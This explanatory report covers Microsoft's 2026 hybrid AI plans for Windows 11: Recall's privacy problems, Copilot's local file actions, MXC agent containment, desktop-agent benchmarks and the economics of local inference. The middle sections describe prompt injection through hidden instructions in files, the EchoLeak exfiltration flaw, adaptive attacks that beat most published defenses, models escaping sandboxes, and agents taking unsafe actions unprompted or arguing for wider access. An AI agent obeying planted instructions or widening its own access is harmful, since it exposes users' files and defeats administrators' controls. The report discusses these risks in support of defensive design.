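In December 2024, Tom's Hardware found that Recall's filter for sensitive information worked on the payment pages of some online shops but missed a card number typed into Notepad. Recall also accepts a PIN when face or fingerprint recognition fails. This is convenient for the owner, but it also lets a controlling partner who knows the PIN open Recall.

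By October 2026, Microsoft was testing an alternative to Recall. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an app that saves selected content and makes it searchable, without recording the screen automatically. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reports that the app is currently called Context Vault and that people have to install it from the Microsoft Store. Early reactions were still negative, which suggests that Recall's reputation also affects similar tools.

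There is no evidence that Context Vault supplies Copilot's local context, despite the similar names. Context Vault collects only what the user adds, whereas local context is useful because the user doesn't have to choose what to include in advance. That makes local context more like Recall, though reading existing files is less intrusive than creating a new record of everything on the screen.

### Objections that encryption doesn't answer

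One objection to Recall is that it can save messages from people who never gave permission. If someone sends a disappearing message on Signal, for example, the recipient's PC may still keep a picture of it. In May 2025, Signal changed its Windows app to block screenshots by default, using a function designed to protect copyrighted video. Its developers argued that Recall still put private messages at risk after the redesign, and that Microsoft had given app makers no proper way to opt out.

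Microsoft responds to such concerns by saying that users control Recall, since they can exclude apps and websites, pause it, and delete snapshots. But only the PC's owner has this control, not the person who wrote the message. Local context raises the same problem. A folder of letters or job applications contains other people's information, but Copilot's permission request will go only to the person using the PC.

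In March 2025, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that an agent that does tasks across a person's apps needs access to nearly all of them, and that a model powerful enough to do the work would almost certainly run in the cloud. Hybrid intelligence partly addresses the concern about the cloud, because local models can now do some of this work, but it doesn't address the concern about access. Copilot becomes more useful as it gains access to more files, so Microsoft has an ongoing reason to ask for more.

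System administrators also "see red" at the prospect of Copilot intervening "freely" in the file system, according to the headline of *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com. "Freely" is an exaggeration, since Microsoft promises to ask for permission and to run local agents in containers with strict limits. But the limits have to be set well, and a file the user has agreed to let Copilot read can still contain hidden instructions meant to mislead an agent.

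In May 2024, within days of Recall's announcement, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office asked Microsoft what safeguards it had in place. The regulator said companies must be open about how they use personal data and process it only as far as a specific purpose requires. The following month, Microsoft changed Recall to give users a real choice about whether to turn it on. Microsoft left the European Economic Area out of the April 2025 release and planned to add it later that year.

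Local context can meet the rule about a specific purpose more easily than Recall can. Recall saves pictures in case they become useful, whereas Copilot can read a lease because someone asked when it ends. "Recent activity" is harder to justify this way if Copilot collects it before anyone asks a question.

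## What can Copilot do on the user's behalf, and what limits it?

Microsoft has announced four kinds of work that Copilot will do on the PC with the user's permission: organizing files, diagnosing and repairing the device, writing code, and running workflows, which are jobs with several linked steps. Organizing files is the only one for which Microsoft has shown in any detail how permission and undoing work. It also hasn't said whether Copilot runs inside MXC, the Windows feature for confining agents.

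### What Microsoft has shown of each action

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft confirmed what it calls local file actions. TecStudio's *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário* (2026), which draws on a report by Windows Latest, describes the demonstration. The user asked Copilot to find analysts' reports in the Downloads folder and put them in a OneDrive folder for sharing. Copilot created a folder called "Analyst Reports" and moved eight PDFs into it one by one. The file names did not identify the PDFs as analysts' reports, so Copilot had to read them.

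Copilot asked for permission to read and change files before it started. The user could choose "Not now" or "Allow for this session", and access ended with the conversation. This is stricter than Microsoft's 2025 experiment with agents, which had an option to always allow access. Copilot also listed the moves on the screen and offered an undo button at the end.

The user decides in a single dialog whether Copilot can read and change files, before Copilot has chosen which ones. It would be safer for Copilot to list the files it plans to move and have the user approve the list first, especially when the destination is a shared folder. Undo can return a file to Downloads, but it can't retrieve a copy that a colleague has already saved.

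Microsoft has shown less about repairs. According to *Copilot is about to become Windows 11's AI tech support* (Endicott, 2026), users will soon be able to ask Copilot what is wrong with their PC and get an answer. To diagnose a problem, Copilot only has to read information, but a repair might replace a driver or reset the network settings. If a new driver disables the Wi-Fi, Copilot loses its connection to any cloud model it was using to fix the problem.

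For code and workflows, Microsoft has promised little beyond asking permission, and an existing setting suggests Copilot may ask less often. A tutorial from October, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, explains how to let Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer office jobs, act automatically in the Copilot app. Microsoft hasn't said whether a similar setting will cover actions on local files.

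| Action | Confirmation | Undo | Record of what Copilot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizing files | One permission per session to read and change files | Button at the end | List of moves on the screen |
| Diagnosing and repairing the PC | User's permission, no details for individual repairs | Microsoft hasn't said | Microsoft hasn't said |
| Writing code | User's permission, no further details | Microsoft hasn't said | Microsoft hasn't said |
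| Running workflows | User's permission; Copilot Cowork has a setting for automatic action | Microsoft hasn't said | Microsoft hasn't said |

The 2025 test of Copilot Actions had broader safeguards. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), a post for testers, warned that the feature might make mistakes and asked people to watch it closely. Testers could take over at any time and review what it had done. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Makes Every Windows 11 PC an AI Copilot Hub* adds that users could pause any action and had to approve sensitive steps. If Microsoft keeps the approval rule, how well it protects users will depend largely on which steps count as sensitive. Deleting a file obviously should count, but moving one into a shared folder can do more harm.

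### Why an agent needs other limits than an ordinary program

The developer of an ordinary program decides in advance what the program will do. A photo program that renames pictures by date follows the same steps each time, so the developer can test them before release. An agent's model chooses each step during the job, based on what it has read so far, and may write new code for a single request, so nobody can test all the steps beforehand.

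Windows traditionally gives a desktop program most of the rights of the person who starts it. This works reasonably well when the program is trustworthy and predictable, but an agent with the same rights can do much more than its task requires. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that only needs to read a server's configuration but changes the settings of a live system. The cause could be a planning error or a prompt injection attack.

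In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a document, an email or a web page. The language model receives the user's request and this text as one stream of tokens and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are commands, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the PC, only a way to get the text to the agent.

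Microsoft has already faced this problem in Copilot. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to make the assistant leak company data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were harmed. Later that year, Microsoft warned on its support page for the experimental Windows agents that malicious text in documents or on the screen could override an agent's instructions.

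Software can look for such text before the model acts on it. Microsoft says in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) that Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, protects against prompt injection in real time, including on home PCs. But such filters have a poor record against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Defender was not among the 12, and models have improved since.

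A defense that stops 99 percent of attacks still leaves a real risk, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A sensible design therefore assumes that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and limits what it can do when that happens.

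### How MXC confines an agent

MXC puts those limits outside the model. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations an agent may use. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's post of 7 October, explains that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". If the agent could edit its own policy, a successful prompt injection could make it do so.

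The developer's software passes the policy to MXC, which translates it into existing operating system controls and starts the agent inside a container. A Windows program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The kernel can refuse a request that the policy doesn't allow, whatever led the model to make it.

Suppose an agent has to sort the Downloads folder according to rules in a separate text file. Its policy gives it read-write access to Downloads, read-only access to the rules, and no network access.

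| What the agent tries to do | What Windows does |
|---|---|
| Read the sorting rules | Permits it |
| Move an invoice into a new folder inside Downloads | Permits it |
| Change the sorting rules | Blocks it |
| Open a letter in Documents | Blocks it |
| Send a file to a website | Blocks it |
| Delete everything in Downloads | Permits it |

If a downloaded PDF contains a hidden instruction to find the user's tax return and send it to a stranger, the model may try to follow it. Both steps will fail, because the agent can't open Documents or reach the internet. But the agent can carry out a hidden instruction to delete every file in Downloads, because its read-write access to that folder normally includes deleting.

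Millward reports that an agent can respond to a refusal by explaining why it couldn't finish, choosing a safe alternative or, where the software supports it, asking the user or an administrator for more access. Asking is useful when the policy was too restrictive, but it is also a weak point, because an agent acting on a malicious instruction might give a plausible reason for needing the Documents folder.

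A cloud model complicates the policy in this example. MXC can contain a whole agent or only some parts, such as its tools and the code the model writes. If it contains the whole agent, the policy must allow a connection to the model's provider. If it contains only the tools, the rest of the agent stays outside with wider access and can send what the tools find to the cloud. An agent with a local model can do the whole job offline, so hybrid intelligence makes a stricter policy possible for private files.

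Simular, one of the companies that work with MXC, has a product similar to the file-sorting example. Its agent, Sai, uses MXC to keep its commands within one permitted workspace and block writes anywhere else. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* links to a demonstration by Simular.

### Process isolation, session isolation and identity

MXC offers two main kinds of container on Windows, which differ in more than file access. One, process isolation, puts a boundary around a single running program. It starts quickly, so it suits coding agents, which may run hundreds of short commands while the developer waits. GitHub Copilot CLI adopted it by June 2026 to restrict the code that its models write and run. The agent still works in the developer's own Windows session.

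Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session, as if a second person had signed in to the same PC. Microsoft's June post says the agent cannot access the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard or mouse. This prevents it from typing into the user's bank website or reading a password the user has just copied. Session isolation suits long-running background jobs. Microsoft planned to support only sessions without a visible desktop at first, which would rule out agents that work by clicking through ordinary programs.

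An isolated session also has its own user account, which gives the agent an identity. An investigator can then see that the agent deleted a file, and an administrator can take away the agent's access without locking the employee out. If the agent had no account of its own, the PC's records may list every deleted file under the name of the person at the keyboard. The account can exist only on that PC, or it can come from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organizations.

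Process isolation doesn't provide the same separation. According to Microsoft's developer page, a coding agent such as GitHub Copilot runs in the user's session, where Windows can tag its processes to show which actions came from the agent. In October, *Microsoft Execution Containers* listed Entra's ability to distinguish agents from people as coming "soon".

Neither container is as strong as a virtual machine, which runs a separate operating system behind a barrier that the processor helps enforce. Microsoft plans to add micro-VMs, small virtual machines that start faster and use less memory than full ones. It recommends them for agents that handle sensitive data or run code from unknown sources, citing research that shows language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

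### Control through Intune and Agent 365

Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company devices, will let administrators set policies centrally, so a large company doesn't have to rely on each employee or developer to write good ones. According to *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026), an administrator creates a policy for all known agents that support MXC, or for particular ones, and marks each folder as "Deny", "Read-only" or "Read-write". As of 20 November, these policies covered only process isolation and were in private preview, available only to selected customers.

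Nair also describes a gap that such controls are meant to close. Many companies block email access from laptops that fail their security checks, but an employee might get around the block by asking an agent to fetch the messages.

Administrators can use Agent 365, Microsoft's system for overseeing agents across an organization, to find agents that the organization doesn't know about. Combined with other Microsoft tools, it can detect 60 types of agent on Windows PCs, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarizes a Dark Reading article. Administrators can then restrict unapproved agents and put approved ones in containers. The 60 types presumably don't include newly written agents.

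People with a PC at home have no administrator to do any of this. They depend on the policy the agent's developer chose and the permission dialogs they see.

### Does Copilot run inside MXC?

There is no public evidence that Copilot runs inside MXC. Millward lists the agents that supported MXC in October, including GitHub Copilot, Codex, OpenClaw and Replit. Anthropic's Claude Code, Perplexity and several others were due to follow. Neither list includes Copilot itself, which is a separate product from GitHub Copilot.

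Microsoft confined Copilot Actions in 2025, before MXC existed. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a feature that was off by default and gave the agent its own standard (non-administrator) account. The agent worked in a contained workspace with a separate desktop. This is close to MXC's session isolation, so Microsoft can confine Copilot in a similar way. Microsoft hasn't said whether the new file actions use that workspace, MXC or neither.

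Whether Copilot supports MXC matters to companies because Nair says the Intune policies apply to agents that do. If it doesn't, an administrator who marks the payroll folder "Deny" would stop GitHub Copilot, but not Copilot, from opening it. The session permission in the Ignite demonstration doesn't give the administrator that control, because the employee grants it.

### "The most secure platform for agents"

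*Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* calls Windows "the most secure platform for agents" and bases this claim on containment, identity and central management. The design is good because it assumes that models will make mistakes, and because MXC's code is public, which gives outsiders a chance to find flaws.

But containment doesn't set Windows apart. MXC also runs on macOS and Linux, and Anthropic had given Claude Code a sandbox on those two systems by October 2025, a year before MXC was ready. The stronger argument for Windows is the link to Entra, Intune and Agent 365, which would let companies manage agents with tools they already have. Much of that link was not yet available when Microsoft made the claim.

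Microsoft itself was much more cautious about MXC in June. Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS* reports that Microsoft warned developers in the code repository not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. Microsoft uses that term for a separation it commits to defending, normally by issuing a security update when someone finds a way through. It also admitted in the repository that some policies the software generated were too permissive, and promised to address this before general availability.

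Version 1.0 came out on 7 October. Two days later, Microsoft described the repository as "Policy-driven, layered isolation and containment", which doesn't settle whether the June warning still applies. General availability alone doesn't make every type of container a security boundary. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) rightly treats the statements about enforcement as Microsoft's product claims. A company that plans to run untrusted code should confirm whether the container it intends to use is a security boundary.

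MXC also depends on the security of Windows, because a flaw in the operating system could let an agent out of its container. ThreatRoundup cites Microsoft's figure of more than 1,000 vulnerabilities fixed in November's monthly update, compared with fewer than 100 in March. The increase is probably due more to AI tools that find bugs than to worse code, and every fix makes Windows safer. Still, Microsoft has offered no comparison with macOS or Linux to support the word "most".

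### What containment cannot prevent

Containment limits where an agent can do damage, but it can't stop the agent from misusing access it needs for the job. The file-sorting agent must be able to move files in Downloads, so Windows won't block it from putting a contract in the folder for old receipts. An agent that may send email can send the wrong attachment. An operating system can't catch these mistakes because both actions are permitted, and it can't tell whether they are what the user intended.

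Permitted actions can also combine in ways the policy's author didn't foresee. In the Ignite demonstration, Copilot moved files into a OneDrive folder. A container could deny an agent all network access and still allow that move, because the move only changes the local disk. OneDrive, a separate program outside the container, would then upload the files. Anyone writing a policy has to know which folders Windows copies to the internet.

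Backups and undo help with damage that stays on the PC. For damage that spreads beyond it, the last safeguard is a person who checks before the agent acts, but people stop reading permission dialogs when they see too many. Good containment can remove the need to ask about harmless steps, which makes people more likely to read the remaining requests properly. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that its sandbox cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84 percent in internal use.

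### How reliably agents complete desktop tasks

Containment can't catch an agent's mistakes, so it matters how often the agent makes them. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of agents on desktop computers. It has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checks the result of each. People completed about 72 percent of them, and the best model at the time completed 12 percent. *Windows Agent Arena*, a Microsoft test from the same year, found a similar gap on Windows 11, where people completed 74.5 percent of the tasks and Microsoft's agent completed 19.5 percent.

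Models have since caught up. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 75 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, and newer models have come out since. The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld in 2025 and found that an agent could do about 15 percent of the tasks entirely by typing commands, instead of operating programs as a person does, and could largely replace the mouse with scripts in another 30 percent. About a tenth of the tasks had serious errors, which makes the scores less precise.

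These results give only a rough idea of what to expect from Copilot. Moving files is easier than many OSWorld tasks if Copilot can do it with a direct command instead of clicking through windows. But the high scores come from frontier models in the cloud, and a small local model would probably do worse. Outsiders can't measure Copilot's file actions until Microsoft releases them.

An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time will still fail about once a month if someone gives it one job each working day. The pass rate doesn't show how much harm a failure does. An agent that gives up and leaves the files where they were scores the same as one that deletes half of them. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of models of that time on 150 tasks in the OSWorld environment. The models sometimes took unsafe actions even when neither the user nor an attacker had asked for anything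 harmful.

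## Does running tasks locally save money?

Running AI tasks on a PC someone already owns can save a little money, but buying a PC for the purpose is much harder to justify. The cloud version of Microsoft's local coding model is now so cheap that even a heavy user would need about five years to recover the extra cost of the PC. Under a flat subscription, Microsoft keeps most of the money saved by running tasks locally.

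### Who pays for the cloud now

GitHub Copilot has charged by usage since 1 June 2026. Most plans include a monthly allowance of AI credits worth one cent each, and GitHub converts the tokens a task uses into credits at the chosen model's price. Developers who run out can buy more. Code completions, the suggestions that appear while a programmer types, use no credits. The table shows the paid plans that GitHub listed in late 2026.

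| Plan | Monthly price per user | Value of included credits |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | $200 |
| Business | $19 | $19 |
| Enterprise | $39 | $39 |
| Copilot access, for eligible large companies | $0 or $10 | None |

Individuals get more credits than they pay for because GitHub added a bonus, the "flex allotment", after users asked whether their allowance would last. Companies also got a bonus, but only for the summer. On 1 September, their included usage fell from $30 to $19 per Business seat and from $70 to $39 per Enterprise seat, while subscription prices stayed the same, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026).

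Microsoft bills separately for Copilot, the general assistant. *¿Cuánto cuesta Copilot?* (Blanco, 2026) describes a free version and paid plans within Microsoft 365. In 2025, Microsoft gave Personal and Family subscribers 60 Copilot requests a month in its office programs and set higher limits on a $19.99 Premium plan. It charged businesses $30 per user per month for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The limits may have changed with the September redesign.

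When customers pay a flat fee, Microsoft bears the cost of each extra request. It spent about $88 billion on buildings and equipment in the year to June 2025, much of it for AI data centers. Moving one request to a PC saves Microsoft only a little electricity, because it has already bought the data center chips. It saves more if enough requests move that it can sell the freed capacity or build less.

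### Who gains when a task moves to the PC

A developer who has used up the month's credits saves the full cloud price of every task that runs locally. One who still has credits saves no money, but can use the credits the task would have taken for something else. A company on the Copilot access plan saves from the first token because it has no allowance.

Microsoft gets the direct saving from running tasks locally when a Copilot subscriber pays a flat fee. Andreou said that gathering tax files without the cloud would be cheaper, but the subscriber doesn't pay that cost. The subscriber gains only if local requests don't count against a usage limit, and Microsoft hasn't said whether they will count.

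Developers who connect a model themselves don't use up their GitHub Copilot quotas, even if the model runs on their own PC, according to GitHub's *Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available* (2026). They don't need a subscription either, according to GitHub's *bring your own key*. It's less clear whether GitHub charges when its own routing picks the local model. The current price list has a single entry for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and doesn't list the PC version separately. The PC version is probably free, because charging cloud prices for it would contradict Microsoft's promise that local models make tokens go further.

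Developers pay for some cloud services whatever PC they own. GitHub's automatic code review, for example, runs on GitHub's infrastructure. A review at the "Balanced" level, which GitHub made the default on 28 September (GitHub, 2026), costs an average of $1.50, plus a separate charge for computing time. A "Lite" review averages $0.25.

### A break-even calculation

The time a PC takes to pay for itself follows from a simple division:

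working days to break even = extra cost of the PC ÷ cloud charges avoided per working day

The Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,599, but that price probably doesn't include the 128 GB of memory that MAI-Code-1.1-Flash needs. That much memory requires the version of the chip with more cores, so Siegal's price of about $3,700 is best treated as a minimum. Someone who would otherwise spend $1,500 on a new laptop would pay at least $2,200 more. The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box has 128 GB and costs $5,999, all of which is an extra expense for a developer who also needs a laptop.

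Suppose a heavy user's coding agents process 40 million tokens of cached input, 3 million of new input and 500,000 of output in a working day. The cached figure is so large because an agent rereads the conversation at every step. At the speeds Microsoft measured, a Surface Laptop Ultra could do this work in about 3.7 hours. A light user's agents process a twentieth as much. The table uses the prices in GitHub's *How model pricing works* but omits the surcharge some providers add for storing text in the cache.

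| Cloud model | Price per million tokens (new input / cached input / output) | Light user, per day | Heavy user, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.20 / $0.02 / $1.20 | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 / $0.20 / $20.00 | $1.50 | $30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 / $0.20 / $40.00 | $2.60 | $52.00 |

The payback depends mostly on which of these models the PC replaces. With 220 working days a year, the results are as follows.

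| PC and the cloud model it replaces | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GB laptop, replacing MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 100 years | 5 years |
| Dev Box, replacing MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 273 years | 14 years |
| 128 GB laptop, replacing Opus 5.5 | 7 years | 4 months |
| Dev Box, replacing Opus 5.5 | 18 years | 11 months |

The four-month payback is misleading because it relies on a comparison with Opus 5.5. A developer who is happy with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash can use it in the cloud for $2 a day, so running it on the PC saves only that amount. Many companies replace their laptops after about four years, before even the heavy user would break even.

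Splitting the work between the PC and the cloud doesn't help much either. If 40 percent of the heavy user's tokens move from Opus 5.5 to the PC, the cloud bill falls by $12 a day. Sending the same work to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the cloud would save $11.20, so running it locally saves only 80 cents more a day to pay for the hardware. Nearly all the savings come from using a smaller model, wherever it runs. The savings GitHub measured with HydraFusion also came from choosing among cloud models.

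The credits included in a subscription lengthen the payback period further. The light user would spend less than $2 a month on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, far below the $15 of credits in a Pro plan, so the PC would never save that user any money. The heavy user would spend about $37 a month, but a Business seat already covers $19 of that, which doubles the laptop's payback period to about ten years.

### Falling cloud prices

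Microsoft recently weakened the case for buying local hardware by releasing a cheaper cloud model. In July, MAI-Code-1-Flash cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to modelcompare.dev's *github-copilot* (2026). In August, GitHub (2026) introduced the model's successor at a list price 73 percent lower, a reduction it attributed to more efficient models and servers. At the old prices, the heavy user's day would have cost $7.50 and the laptop would have paid for itself in 16 months instead of five years, assuming the price of cached input fell in proportion.

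Further cuts in cloud prices could mean that the hardware never pays for itself. At $2 a day, the heavy user saves $440 in the first year. If cloud prices then fall by 20 percent a year, the savings drop to $352 in the second year and $282 in the third, and the total approaches $2,200 but never reaches it. If prices fall any faster, the buyer never recovers the cost of the hardware.

Cloud prices can also rise. The promotional price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in GitHub Copilot, for example, was due to double on 1 December. Running tasks on a PC avoids such increases and any cuts in usage allowances, which has some value to a company that must set its budget a year ahead.

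### What "unmetered intelligence" costs

Local use is "unmetered" in that nobody charges for each token, but the owner has paid for a machine with a fixed, modest top speed. At current cloud prices, an hour of the heavy user's local work would cost about 54 cents. The laptop does that work for about 800 hours a year, or 9 percent of the time. A cloud provider can keep its chips busy around the clock and serve many customers at once, which helps explain its low prices.

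Electricity adds little to the cost of running tasks locally. If the whole laptop draws 100 watts for 3.7 hours, it uses 0.37 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 7 cents at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Battery life is a bigger problem. A chip running at 80 watts, the top of the range for RTX Spark, would drain an 80-watt-hour battery in an hour, even without counting the screen's power use. Long local jobs therefore require the laptop to be plugged in.

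Time spent waiting can cost more than everything except the PC. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, two extra minutes of waiting a day cancel the $2 saving. Background jobs avoid this cost because nobody is waiting for them to finish.

Local hardware saves the most money when an agent uses it day and night. If the agent kept a Dev Box as busy around the clock as the heavy user's laptop is during those 3.7 hours, the same work would cost about $13 a day in the cloud. Counting the cost of electricity, the Dev Box would pay for itself in about 16 months. This case is plausible because Microsoft is designing Windows for such agents, but the owner must have enough useful work to keep a small model busy all night.

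### Signal65's case for local AI

Microsoft commissioned the best-known paper on these savings, *Unmetered Intelligence*, from the research firm Signal65, which published it in September 2026. Ryan Shrout, who wrote it, says Microsoft reviewed it for factual accuracy and terminology but did not influence its conclusions. The paper's main chart shows the cost of cloud-only AI rising with use while the cost of hybrid AI levels off. Signal65 labels the curves "illustrative" and plans to replace them with measurements from its own hardware tests.

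The paper's most striking number is a five- to tenfold cut in inference costs. Signal65 took it from CloudZero, a company that sells software for tracking cloud costs, and from other industry research. The cut comes from routing requests by difficulty, caching, and batching (processing requests in groups) together, compared with sending everything to a frontier model. None of these techniques requires a local model. In the example above, switching from Opus 5.5 to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the cloud cuts the bill fifteenfold without a new PC. Signal65 also gives price ranges for Windows PCs, from $800 to more than $50,000, but doesn't compare them with the savings.

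Its argument about growing use is stronger. It cites figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures showing that companies' spending on access to AI models rose from about $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, even as the price of a token fell. If a company's use doubles each year while prices halve, its bill stays the same, and so does the saving from a PC that takes over a fixed share of the work. But a single PC soon reaches its limit. The heavy user's laptop could handle about twice its current load in an eight-hour day.

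Signal65 also sees confidentiality as a benefit of running tasks locally. Companies that use cloud models reveal some of their knowledge, including the corrections their staff make when a model is wrong. A company with valuable secrets might reasonably pay thousands of dollars to avoid that, but its main reason would be confidentiality, with cheaper tokens as an added benefit.

Independent developers tend to start with the hardware they have. In Visual Studio Magazine's *using local ai to cut copilot usage based billing shock* (2026), a tester who wanted to reduce a GitHub Copilot bill began by asking local models to fix one obvious bug in a tiny program. The low-powered company laptop was so unsuitable that the tester did most of the testing on a personal gaming laptop with 32 GB of memory and a separate graphics chip. The developer mattvsts (2026), in *Own your costs before looking at local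 models*, had more success with a basic MacBook Air, which ran a 9-billion-parameter model and left room for other programs. Using a PC like that costs almost nothing extra, so even saving 10 cents a day is worthwhile if the small model's answers are good enough. However, mattvsts would get cloud spending under control first.

### Is Microsoft doing this for itself?

Microsoft has its own reasons to promote local AI. It earns money from Surface PCs and from Windows on other makers' machines, and few ordinary office tasks give people a reason to buy 128 GB of memory. Signal65's paper openly links the value of unmetered intelligence to "newer, more capable hardware paired with Windows". Monterie (2026), in *Microsoft introduceert hybride ai voor Windows 11*, notes that suitable hardware is considerably more expensive, though he thinks it has advantages, including a lower risk of unexpectedly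 high cloud bills.

The second reason is Microsoft's computing bill. Years before the October event, an article about Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite chip, copied on windowscentral.pages.dev, named lower server costs as Microsoft's benefit from hybrid computing. When a Copilot request runs on a customer's PC instead of Microsoft's servers, the customer pays for the chip and the electricity, so Microsoft's profit rises if subscription prices stay the same.

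But users can save money too. Some developers chose local AI without Microsoft's encouragement. Ewerlof, in *local llms for agentic coding*, describes specializing in local models for three years, primarily to keep down the cost of developing an AI-powered app. And when customers pay for every token, running tasks locally reduces Microsoft's revenue as well as its costs. GitHub Copilot, which charges by usage, was due to get local models first, whereas a plan designed only to benefit Microsoft would move flat-rate work to the PC and leave metered work in the cloud.

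Copilot subscribers will benefit from Microsoft's savings only if the company passes them on. It could raise usage limits, lower prices, or exempt local requests from the limits. An exemption would cost Microsoft very little, because those requests would run on the customer's own PC.

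## What has reached users, and on which PCs?

By early December 2026, developers could run a local model in GitHub Copilot. There was no sign that Microsoft had released the hybrid features it promised for its general Copilot assistant. Several other items were still in preview.

The table compares what Microsoft promised on 7 October with what had reached users two months later. It also includes Copilot Code, the part of the Copilot app that builds programs, which Microsoft announced in September. Items marked "No release found" may have been rolled out quietly or gradually.

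| Feature | Promised date | Status in early December | Required PC | Country and subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXC | 7 October | Generally available | Windows 11 | No limit named |
| Local model and automatic routing in GitHub Copilot | End of October | Local model in use by 4 November; routing documented for VS Code | Over 120 GB of memory recommended | GitHub account |
| Copilot using local context, local models and actions | "In the coming months" | Demonstrated in November; no release found | Copilot+ PC | Not announced |
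| New Windows Search | Preview from 7 October | Preview; no final release found | Not announced | Windows Insiders in the experimental channel |
| Copilot inside Windows Search | Later in 2026 | No release found | Not announced | Selected markets, not named |
| Intune policies for MXC | "Soon" | Private preview on 20 November | Windows 11 | Customers selected by Microsoft |
| Surface Laptop Ultra and other RTX Spark PCs | From 16 October | Surface Laptop Ultra in testers' hands | – | Not announced |
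| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | November | No delivery found | – | US only |
| DGX Station PCs with Windows | Later in 2026 | No release found | – | Not announced |
| Copilot Code | "In the coming weeks" (September) | Preview since 4 December | No special hardware named | US and Canada; Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro |

Few of these items were clearly late by December. "Soon" and "in the coming months" are not firm deadlines, and anything due "later in 2026" still had a few weeks left. The Dev Box is the only product whose date had passed without confirmation that it had shipped, though Microsoft may have released it without press coverage.

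### GitHub Copilot's local model

Nikoletich and Schaefer promised developers a local coding model and software that decides when to use it, both by the end of October. The model arrived roughly on time. On 4 November, El Bruno wrote about running MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the GitHub Copilot app. The same day, Vijayan published a demonstration on an RTX Spark PC in which the model searched a codebase for unused code and outdated settings, then wrote a plan for removing them. This is a low-risk job for a local model, because a wrong entry in the plan does no harm until somebody acts on it.

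It is harder to tell whether the automatic choice met the deadline. VS Code's documentation describes it as working, with Auto able to send suitable requests to the local model and fall back on a cloud model. But the documentation is undated, and GitHub replaced Auto with Fusion on 28 October, though VS Code still offers Auto to people whose accounts can't use Fusion. GitHub hasn't made clear whether Fusion can also send work to the PC. If it can't, most developers will have to select the local model themselves.

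GitHub Copilot's command-line tool began accepting local models in April, but users had to find a model and run it with separate software. In the autumn, GitHub began supplying a model and, in VS Code, managing it too. Developers must sign in to GitHub to use this model in VS Code, but they can connect their own model there without signing in.

### Two attempts to set it up

Setup in the GitHub Copilot app was still laborious in early November. El Bruno's copy of the app couldn't find the program that runs the model, so he had to install llama.cpp (a free program for running language models on PCs), update a Windows component and tell the app where to look.

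A second blogger, mniehaus (2026), had more trouble in *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM*. The workstation met the published hardware requirements but ran Windows Server 2025, which lacks the necessary support. mniehaus spent three hours moving the graphics card to a virtual machine and getting back to the first step. The usual installer for llama.cpp also lacked the files for CUDA, Nvidia's software for doing calculations on its graphics chips, so the blogger added them by hand and may have to do so again after every update. The official instructions, which mniehaus thought "aren't great", seemed to assume an RTX Spark PC.

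The app also sets a memory budget for models, which can mislead because it counts ordinary memory. On mniehaus's virtual machine, the app found 102 GB free and allowed models to use 80 percent of it, or about 82 GB. That is nominally enough for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash with its full context, but ordinary memory didn't help when El Bruno's graphics cards ran out of their own.

Both bloggers are experienced users with unusual machines. An RTX Spark laptop, the machine Microsoft had in mind, should avoid El Bruno's problem because it has shared memory. The speeds that Wiggers and Microsoft measured on such PCs are encouraging, but they don't show how well Auto chooses between the PC and the cloud.

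### Copilot's hybrid features

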